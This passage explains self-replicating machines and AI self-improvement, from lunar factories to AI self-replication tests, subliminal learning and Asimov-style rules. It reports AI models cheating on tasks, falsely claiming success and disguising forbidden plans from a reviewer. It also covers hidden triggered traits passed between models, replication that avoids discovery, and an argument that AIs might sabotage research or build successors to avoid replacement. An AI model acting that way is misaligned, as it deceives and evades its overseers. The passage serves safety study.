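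This also makes closure by weight a misleading measure. The chips in a robot may weigh only a few grams, so robots that can't make them could still supply more than 99.9 percent of their own weight. But they can't build more working robots without the chips, so whoever sells the chips can slow or stop their growth.

Later designers accepted this and planned to start with low closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a 2012 plan by NASA researchers, begins with equipment that can't reproduce and that people operate by remote control. Each round of machinery makes a larger share of the next, until the industry needs nothing from Earth and runs itself. The model requires as little as 12 tons of cargo over about 20 years. By then the industry weighs from 156 tons, with 60 humanoid robots, to 40,000 tons, with as many as 100,000. Because this range is so wide, the model is more useful for showing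 a possible order of steps than for predicting a result.

### What robots have built so far

In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University showed a robot that made a working copy of itself. The robot was a tower of four identical cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide, that could swivel and grip their neighbours with electromagnets. In about two and a half minutes, the tower bent over, picked up loose cubes and stacked them into a second tower that could do the same. This is a real case of self-replication, but it is close to the example of the missing fuse, because each cube already contained a motor and a small computer. People also made the cubes, wrote the program, placed fresh cubes where the tower could reach them and supplied electricity through the table.

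In a 2015 experiment at the University of Cambridge, a "mother" robot chose which "children" to build. The mother, an ordinary industrial arm, glued each child together from one to five plastic cubes with small motors inside. It measured how far each child travelled, kept the features of the best ones and varied the rest. After ten generations, the fastest children moved about twice as fast as the fastest of the first generation. People supplied the arm, cubes, motors and glue, and set the goal of travelling far. The mother itself did not improve, so better children did not make the next round of design any faster.

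In 2025, Lipson, by then at Columbia University, and his colleagues described robots that grow by absorbing parts. The robots are made of magnetic bars that can lengthen, shorten and crawl. Several bars can join into a flat shape, then fold themselves into a three-dimensional one. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. Absorbing parts in this way is closer to growth and repair than to reproduction, and people had made every bar, including its motor and battery.

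All of these machines work with a handful of elaborate parts, whereas commercial factories use thousands of simple parts and a lot of human help. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary reported at the time. The plan still included 100 supervisory staff in the first year. Some writers expected a feedback loop in which using robots to build robots would lower their price, lower prices would increase sales, and the extra revenue would pay for more automation.

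Industrial robots became common, but the feedback loop was weak. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and at the recent growth rate that number would double only every eight years. Robots have helped build robots for more than four decades without causing runaway growth. One likely reason is that the arms could not see or plan, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. Cheap arms did little to reduce that cost, but better AI might, so the history is only partly reassuring.

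Humanoid robots are the newest case. In a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. One of the best-known factories, Agility Robotics' RoboFab in the United States, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year. The company hopes to reach 10,000 a year with a staff of 500. Robotic arms already help make other robots, but people still design the robots, run the factories and do much of the assembly, and the parts come from hundreds of other companies.

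### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion. Robot factories would build more robot factories, and physical production would grow far faster than it ever has.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a possible sequence in which AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually extremely small machines do much of the building. It estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that the tiny machines might one day do so in days or weeks.

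The doubling times shrink because of Wright's law, a pattern economists have found in many industries. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making one falls by roughly the same percentage. Suppose each doubling of the robot population cuts the time for the next doubling by 20 percent. If the first takes 12 months, the eleventh takes about six weeks. As with the growth equation for software, infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time, here five years, so some physical limit must stop the pattern before then.

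AI systems that learn more from experience would reach short doubling times sooner. If human engineers needed to make 100 billion robots before they could double production every month, AI systems that learned ten times as much from each robot would need to make only 10 billion.

Wright's law is decent evidence that robots will get cheaper, but poor evidence about monthly doubling. Researchers have observed it in single industries, such as solar panel manufacturing, which could buy steel, electricity and machinery from the rest of the economy. If robots became a large part of the economy, those suppliers would have to speed up too.

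Biology suggests that much faster replication is physically possible. A comment under Forethought's article notes that fruit flies can double their total weight every one to three days, and proposes growing huge numbers of such small creatures and merging them into larger biological robots. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and nobody knows how to design an insect that can build a mine, so the comparison doesn't give engineers a way to reach such short doubling times.

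The most careful estimate starts with the existing economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumed that AI systems and robots do all the work that people now do, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If $100 worth of machines can produce $100 worth of new machines in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the economy doubles in a year. (Von Neumann, as it happens, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.)

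The economy was estimated to double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

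Binder's approach avoids the main weakness of the lunar factory. A whole industrial economy already makes its own steel, motors and chips, so its closure is nearly complete apart from human labour. But the tables record purchases in dollars and don't show whether any one country could make the specialised machines it now buys abroad. The calculation also assumes AI that can do everything people do, which is the assumption most in doubt. Binder acknowledges that today's systems are not close to this.

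If some jobs can't be automated, Binder argues, the workers who lose other jobs can do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. The argument works for jobs that most people can learn quickly, but it is weaker if the remaining tasks need rare skills. For example, large numbers of former warehouse workers couldn't be trained within four years to maintain the machines that make advanced chips.

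The first doublings would also be slower than the later ones. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, because there are hardly any robots to start with and few machines to make them. Electricity supply would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Denain and Rivière looked at this early period in more detail, assuming that human engineers and workers still run the factories. In their analysis, the main limit is the supply of reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs about six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. Even if every one went into a humanoid, factories could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in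 about two and a half years.

This is the chip example with real parts, except that nothing prevents people from making more reducers. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous. New factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

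The historical evidence is similar. American fighter plane production was growing by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and almost tripled every year during the mobilisation. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with unlimited government money.

These estimates are compatible with Binder's because they describe the first few years, when people still do most of the building. An industrial explosion may well be possible after that, but it would be slower than the software loop. It would also be more visible, because thousands of factories, mines and power stations are hard to build in secret.

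### Programs that copy themselves

A program can reproduce by copying its files, without mining materials or making parts. But the copy needs a suitable computer to run on, and the largest models need servers with several expensive chips. To achieve the software equivalent of closure, an AI system that copied itself without its developer's help would need somewhere to run, money to pay for it, and access to the accounts and networks involved.

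Suppose a copy needs a server that rents for $400 a day and can earn $500 a day by doing odd jobs online, so it saves $100 a day. If a second server requires a month's rent of $12,000 in advance, the copy can pay to run another copy after 120 days. If it earns only $390 a day, it runs out of money and stops, no matter how easily it can copy its files. A copy that stole computing time would avoid the rent, but it would have to avoid discovery, since the owner of the server can switch it off.

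Researchers test the skills involved separately and under controlled conditions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, covers two years of the institute's tests. In those two years, the success rate of AI models on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

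The institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. It found no evidence that any model had yet spontaneously tried to replicate.

A model could do well on the separate tasks and still fail at the whole. If replication requires five steps in a row and the model has a 60 percent chance of completing each, it completes all five only about 8 percent of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 90 percent, it completes all five about 59 percent of the time. This is worrying because a fairly ordinary improvement in the separate skills could turn replication from a rare success into a common one, and evaluators would get little warning from the average score on simple tasks.

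The institute's judgement applied to the models of 2025. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, particularly at long tasks on computers, so "unlikely" shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The test results don't show that those models can replicate outside a laboratory either, because simplified tests leave out much of what real companies do to monitor their networks, check identities and close suspicious accounts.

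### Why copying is not improving

More copies of an AI system can do more work, but each copy is no more capable than the original. Freitas and Zachary made a similar distinction for physical machines, between "replication" and "evolution", an increase in a machine's complexity. Their lunar factories could have improved over the generations, but only because people on Earth would have sent them better designs.

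Random copying errors are unlikely to improve AI systems. Living things evolve because their copies vary a little and some variants do better. Computers check files for errors as they copy them, so the thousandth copy of an AI system is normally identical to the first. If a copy is different, somebody has probably changed it on purpose.

Running many copies of a model can sometimes make up for its lack of ability. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a hard problem, a thousand copies working independently will almost certainly include one that solves it. Together the copies are much more capable than one if a program can check their answers, but the extra copies are little help if nobody can tell the right answers from the 990 or so wrong ones.

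Extra copies could also work as AI researchers, but to train a better successor they would still need a large data centre, which copies scattered across rented or stolen servers would not have.

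## How people could lose control over successive generations

People control an AI system as long as they can notice when it does something they don't want and can still change it. This takes time, because someone has to spot the fault, find its cause, decide what to do and retrain the system. If the faulty system has helped to build its successor in the meantime, people have two systems to repair, and the newer one is more capable. Faster improvement is therefore dangerous even if no machine has hostile aims, because it leaves people less time to correct their mistakes.

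People can also lose control of a system when no successor is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test that should have kept the agents isolated. With successive generations, a fault can also persist after the system it started in has been replaced.

### Generations that arrive before the tests finish

In the earlier example with returns to research of 2, the first four doublings of the software took 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Suppose a company builds a new model at each doubling and needs six months to test each one properly. The testers finish testing the first model before the second arrives, and the second just as the third arrives. By the time they finish testing the fourth, the company has already used it to help build two more.

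Automation can shorten some tests but not all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Suppose a fault shows up in one out of every 1,000 week-long tasks. Testers would have to run about 3,000 of those tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. They could run them all in the same week if they had enough chips, but the company also needs those chips to train its next model.

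Outside inspection is even slower. METR needed about eleven weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, which finished training three models between July and October 2026.

People could lose control if a company starts building the next model before it has tested the last one. In principle, this is the easiest of these risks to prevent, because the company only has to wait and nothing technical stops it from doing so. But it might not want to wait if a competitor is about to overtake it. Vinge thought this incentive would defeat any ban.

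### Designs that people cannot inspect

Waiting helps only if the testers can understand what they're testing. People can't read a modern AI model's aims from its billions of numbers, so they judge it by its behaviour and by whatever research they can do on it. As AI systems take over that research, people increasingly depend on one generation's work to decide whether the next is safe.

Some researchers propose to do this deliberately. People would first become confident that one generation of AI agents isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). Those agents would help check the second generation for scheming, the second would help check the third, and so on. The researchers hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the one that checks it.

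In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They distinguish "crisp" research tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in conversation, and judge how much it reveals about the behaviour they care about.

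They also have to combine the evidence from different tests. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. If they all miss it for the same reason, the chance is still 10 percent. Agents built from the same model are likely to miss the same faults, so a thousand favourable reports from them may provide little more evidence than a single report.

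Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect that AI systems' mistakes will be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those that judges miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Eventually, the case for a system's safety might rest on arguments that no person can follow.

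Developers have already seen cruder versions of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can catch this kind of dishonesty fairly easily because they know the task was impossible.

Science normally recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible substance that carried light waves, and their mistake did little harm. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the error. A convincing safety report therefore isn't enough, although this argument doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. It is also much stronger for systems that could do irreversible damage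 than for today's chatbots, whose failures developers find and fix all the time.

### Faults that pass to the next generation

Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning", which suggests that filtering out objectionable text before training may not be a sufficient precaution.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. Then they train a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining numbers and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often chooses cats, although nobody told it to love cats and its training data contained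 no words.

A likely explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same internal numbers. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which "random" numbers it picks. Training the student to pick the same ones changes it in a similar direction, so it comes to favour cats too. This fits another of Cloud and colleagues' results. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different origin.

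Cloud and colleagues also showed that misaligned behaviour, not just a harmless love of owls, could pass from teacher to student. To test this with cheating, Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it always tried to hack a chess program it couldn't beat honestly, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to hack the program in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did this 23.5 percent of the time for women's names and never for men's. This is worrying because testers who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the behaviour.

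Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it leaves the model's own numbers fixed and trains a small add-on instead. In one test, training with a medium-sized add-on raised the share of the time a model chose wolves from 9 to 50 percent, but training with a very large one raised it only to 10 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen throughout training.

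But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect when training a whole model, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA. The effect also appeared between models with different origins, though it was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student in 97 percent of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting numbers and the order of their training data, this happened in 19 percent of runs, and the typical gain was less than one point. The models were tiny by current standards, so these figures may not apply to frontier AI.

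Better filters probably won't solve the problem. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a teacher reword ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training on that text raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points even when the text contradicted the preference. The student also doesn't have to read anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained on its own answers and still picked up a trait through the scores a judge model gave them. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

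Developers can therefore reduce the risk by tracking which model produced their data and by using data and scores from models with a different origin. They can also test the older model before using its output, but this helps only if the tests find the fault.

Even a small risk of passing on a fault adds up over many generations. Suppose each generation of robots has a 99 percent chance of keeping its intended aims, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a line of robots that has lost them. After 50 generations, about 40 percent of lines would have lost their intended aims, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605.

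Both assumptions may be wrong. People do correct faults, and if they caught and repaired nine out of ten losses before building the next generation, about 95 percent of lines would keep their aims through all 50 generations. The generations also aren't independent, because they share code, data and tests. Suppose 99 percent of training methods preserve a system's aims forever and the other 1 percent fail immediately. If each line uses its own method, 99 percent of lines will keep their aims through all 50 generations. But if every company uses the same method, they will all succeed or all fail.

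The risk might also grow as successors become harder to check. If it starts at 1 percent and grows by a twentieth with each generation, it reaches about 11 percent by the fiftieth, and about 12 percent of lines still have their original aims by then. Aims can also change partially. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes acquired a trait similar to the teacher's but not identical. Many small changes of this kind could take a line far from its original aims, even if each generation closely resembled its parent.

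### Copies that spread best

People can also lose control even if no particular system is faulty. If AI systems vary and some variants spread more than others, those variants become common whether or not anybody wanted them to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

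A change that gives a system even a small advantage in being copied can spread to most systems. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a change that lets it spread 20 percent faster than the rest in each round of copying. After 38 rounds, copies with the change are in the majority. The change might make a system better at its job, but it might also make the system flatter its users or be awkward to replace.

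Developers who alter their models on purpose would produce most of the variation, and customers choosing between those models would do most of the selecting. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people develop new ones that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand. A company looking for the best research assistant might buy such a system for its results, and each purchase would leave people understanding less about their machines.

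The comparison with evolution can mislead, because people can decide which variants spread. Farmers have bred gentle cattle for thousands of years, although gentleness would be of little use in the wild. If buyers and regulators reliably rejected deceptive AI systems, selection would favour honest ones. But they can reject only the deception they notice, so if they missed some, they would be selecting for systems that hide it well. Physical machines that evolve raise the same concern, and researchers have proposed safeguards for them too.

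### Whether a designer can trust its successor

The Gödel machine, which gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name, is an attempt to make each step of self-improvement completely reliable. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a way of solving problems, a formula that scores its success, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the program makes the change.

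The machine could leave its code alone and keep searching, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The machine can't accept a quick gain that rules out a larger one later if it can prove that the larger one is worth waiting for. It can even replace the part of itself that searches for proofs.

This reliability severely limits which improvements the machine can make. Schmidhuber acknowledged that it has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. The proofs also depend on the axioms and the scoring formula. If people write a formula that rewards the wrong thing, the machine will become better at doing the wrong thing, even though it has proved that each change is useful according to the formula.

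Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper difficulty in their work on self-modifying agents. Suppose a parent system acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. The parent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, because the successor is supposed to find actions that the parent can't. Instead, the parent has to reason in general terms that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe, and that any action it has proved safe really is safe.

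The problem is in the second half of that reasoning, which requires the parent to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system able to do ordinary arithmetic can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The parent can therefore approve actions it has checked itself, but it can't prove that the successor's other proofs are trustworthy. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this problem by its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

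A parent can avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the parent can prove reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This resembles the decline that von Neumann wanted to rule out.

No company builds AI systems that act only on formal proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from training a better model. It limits how certain a designer can be, and a designer willing to accept 99 percent confidence in each new system can continue. But the remaining 1 percent chance of error accumulates over 50 generations.

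Later work suggests that designers can't protect a single good quality by itself either. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property generally persists from one agent to the next only if the properties that support it persist too. For example, an honest but careless AI system might build a dishonest successor by accident. To show that honesty will last, researchers would also have to show that carefulness will last, along with whatever carefulness depends on.

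### Whether AI systems would try to improve themselves

A designer will build a better system only if it can and has a reason to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI system with a goal would have such a reason, because an improvement to its software or hardware can help it reach that goal for the rest of its existence. A better chess program would win more games and a better factory system would make more goods, so both would have a reason to improve even if nobody had told them to.

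Omohundro also called it "a hopeless task" to keep AI systems from improving themselves. In the talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he imagined a system whose makers had given it an aversion to changing its own code. It might build other agents to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old code and improve that instead. He thought people should concentrate on making the improved systems behave well.

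In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib replied that an AI system would face the same danger from its successor that people face from AI. Suppose a company rewards a system for making paper clips, but training leaves it with the aim of bending metal into paper clip shapes. The system builds a more capable successor and rewards it in the same way, but the successor discovers that casting is quicker and acquires the aim of casting instead. The two then compete for the same metal, and the older system will probably lose. Good had raised a simpler version with his selfish machine.

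Training can produce the wrong aim. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the system learned to collect every key. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

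Salib thought the outcome would depend on the order in which AI systems gained three abilities: improving AI, recognising that a smarter machine might be dangerous, and aligning a successor. He expected them to recognise the danger first and learn alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AI systems reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

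A calculation shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a system can achieve 100 units of its goal without building a successor. A successor with the same goal would achieve 150 units, and one with a different goal would achieve none. Building the successor makes sense only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of having the same goal. If a successor with the same goal could achieve only 110 units, the chance would have to be above about 91 percent. Omohundro himself noted that many changes would be bad from the system's own point of view, so the two agree on more than their titles suggest.

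The calculation changes if people may replace the system anyway. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that its developer will replace it with a model that has other aims, and that building its own successor would prevent this. Doing nothing is then worth only 50 units, so a one in three chance that the successor has the same goal is enough to justify building it. AI companies regularly replace their models, which weakens Salib's argument considerably.

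Salib's argument also applies only to systems that pursue their own goals. He acknowledged that people might use AI systems as tools to improve AI, and called this a serious danger. That describes nearly all the AI research that AI systems do today. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code because the company's engineers ask it to, so progress doesn't depend on whether Claude has any reason to want a successor. The progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute Salib's prediction, but it doesn't give his argument much practical value either. Omohundro's argument is also hard to test, because nobody knows to what extent today's models have lasting goals.

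Reluctant AI systems wouldn't necessarily be safe, either. Salib suggested that they might corrupt research data or add bugs to code to stop people from building better AI. He presented this as a way machines might protect people from their own mistakes, but if machines were secretly sabotaging people's work, people would already have lost control of them.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

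AI systems can also help to correct faults, and the best evidence is fairly encouraging. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known alignment failures in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

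The agents couldn't see the test questions, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use a method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. They still reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison was unfair to the researchers. They couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But a company can afford that many attempts when an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

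In another experiment, closer to the problem of successive generations, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare alignment training for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker system can help align a stronger one, at least when the gap is small, as it was here (two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index). However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten failures.

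All of this depends on people knowing what to measure. The agents can't work on a failure that nobody has discovered, or one that was too minor in earlier models for anyone to write a test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training, which matters a great deal if the model will be the basis for a successor. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers can usually detect gains in capability much sooner than gains in alignment.

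The agents sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. However, the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots.

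## Rules proposed for robots and other self-reproducing machines

The people of Butler's *Erewhon* destroyed their reproducing machines. Most later writers have instead looked for rules that would let people keep such machines but limit how they reproduce. The best-known rules for robots, however, don't cover reproduction.

### Asimov's laws and the Procreation Law

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov drew up his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which puts the safety of humanity above that of any individual. Under these laws, a robot could build a thousand others as long as nobody got hurt, and would have to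 if a person ordered it to.

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment and asked what else the laws would need in order to work. Asimov required every robot to obey the laws at all times, so people would have to make it illegal to manufacture one that didn't. Clarke reasoned that in a world full of robots, robots would do the designing and manufacturing, so the ban would have to apply to them too. His Procreation Law forbids a robot to "take any part in the design or manufacture" of another robot unless the Laws of Robotics also govern the new robot's actions.

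This forbids much less than a ban on machines making machines. Robots could still design better robots and build any number of them, and each generation could be far more capable than the last.

The condition applies to every generation because the Procreation Law is one of the Laws of Robotics. If robot A builds robot B, A must make sure that all the laws apply to B, including the Procreation Law, so B must do the same when it builds robot C. If the first robot obeys the laws and no robot ever makes a mistake, every descendant will obey them too.

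But suppose A installs every law in B correctly except the Procreation Law. B harms nobody, follows orders and passes every test of how it treats people, but it is free to build C with no laws at all. The danger therefore first appears one generation after the fault. If each robot builds two more, the tenth generation after A will have 1,024 robots. A fault in one of A's two offspring could leave 512 of them without laws, while the same fault in a single ninth-generation robot could affect only two.

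Clarke also proposed a Meta-Law, under which a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions. A robot without laws would then shut itself down. But part of the robot has to check for the laws, and a builder that leaves out the laws might leave out that part too. Clarke thought the Meta-Law might strain both the technology and the logic behind it.

It is also unclear what counts as having the laws. In one Asimov story, officials obtain robots that can't injure people but don't have to rescue them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to catch it. In a later novel, the characters realise that designers can change the laws' effect by redefining "human being". A robot could therefore give its successor the same laws with a narrower definition of "human" and still comply with the wording of the Procreation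 Law.

The words "any part" cause a different problem. Clarke describes a story in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another, which doesn't know this, serves the milk and poisons someone. Similarly, a robot that makes gears can't know whether one will end up in a robot without laws. If the Procreation Law applies only when a robot knows what it is helping to build, people can get round it by dividing up the work, but if it applies regardless, the robot may have to stop making gears.

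Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably control robots. He noted that Asimov had expected compliance to be harder to check once robots designed and made other robots. The Procreation Law still describes well what has to stay true from one generation of robots to the next, but it gives no method for keeping it true. Researchers studying self-modifying agents later looked for such a method and found that Löb's theorem was an obstacle.

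### Replicators that could live in the wild

The Procreation Law can work only if robots understand it. A self-replicating machine might be no more intelligent than a bacterium, so rules for such machines have to restrict what people build.

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave an early warning in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He imagined an "egg" machine whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities or raise chickens. He expected people to stay in control of the programs, but thought unwise use could quickly lead to ecological disaster.

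In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines small enough to build things atom by atom. He calculated that if one of these machines could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials long before then.

The danger therefore depends on what the machines can use as raw material. Machines that need special chemicals stop reproducing when the supply runs out. Drexler feared machines that could use almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, an outcome he called "gray goo". In the terms used for the lunar factory, such machines would have complete closure nearly everywhere on Earth.

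Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much wider audience in April 2000 with his Wired magazine article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, including work on self-replicating machines. This is stricter than a ban on building such machines, because it also forbids research into how to build them. The argument for this rule is that an accident with an ordinary machine usually stays where it happens, while a replicator that escapes can multiply.

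The main objection is that people would have to give up the benefits. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) argued that advanced nanotechnology might greatly reduce poverty, disease and the damage from natural disasters, which kill thousands and sometimes millions of people every year. He thought nobody should give up that chance lightly, least of all people who suffer little from these problems. The point is reasonable, although the benefits were as hypothetical as the gray goo.

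The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, had been drafting less drastic guidelines since a workshop in February 1999. The participants, who included Drexler, were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article came out. They invited him to discuss it, and he suggested using insurance to give developers a financial reason to comply. The June 2000 version proposes cheaper insurance for organisations that certify they follow the guidelines.

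The central rule of the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines allow replication in a controlled setting, such as a factory. They also discourage any design that lets replicators evolve, since a safe machine might have unsafe descendants.

One of the Foresight Institute's design rules uses encryption to prevent evolution. In von Neumann's machine, an error in the description could pass to later generations. The institute asks designers to encrypt the description so that any copying error scrambles all of it. The faulty copy then fails completely instead of working slightly differently, so it has no descendants.

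Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but said people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed their rules for experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The Foresight Institute had used those rules as its model because privately funded laboratories submitted their experiments for review even though they didn't have to. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because biologists already had the technique and reviewers could examine real experiments, while nobody had built a replicator of the kind Drexler described. Zyvex, the first company to support the guidelines, employed two of the people who had helped write them.

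The guidelines also protect much better against accidents than against malice. The participants didn't endorse a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. This is a serious concern with machines that multiply, because one violator could be enough to cause harm. But voluntary guidelines have the same weakness, and people who ignore them don't have to hide it.

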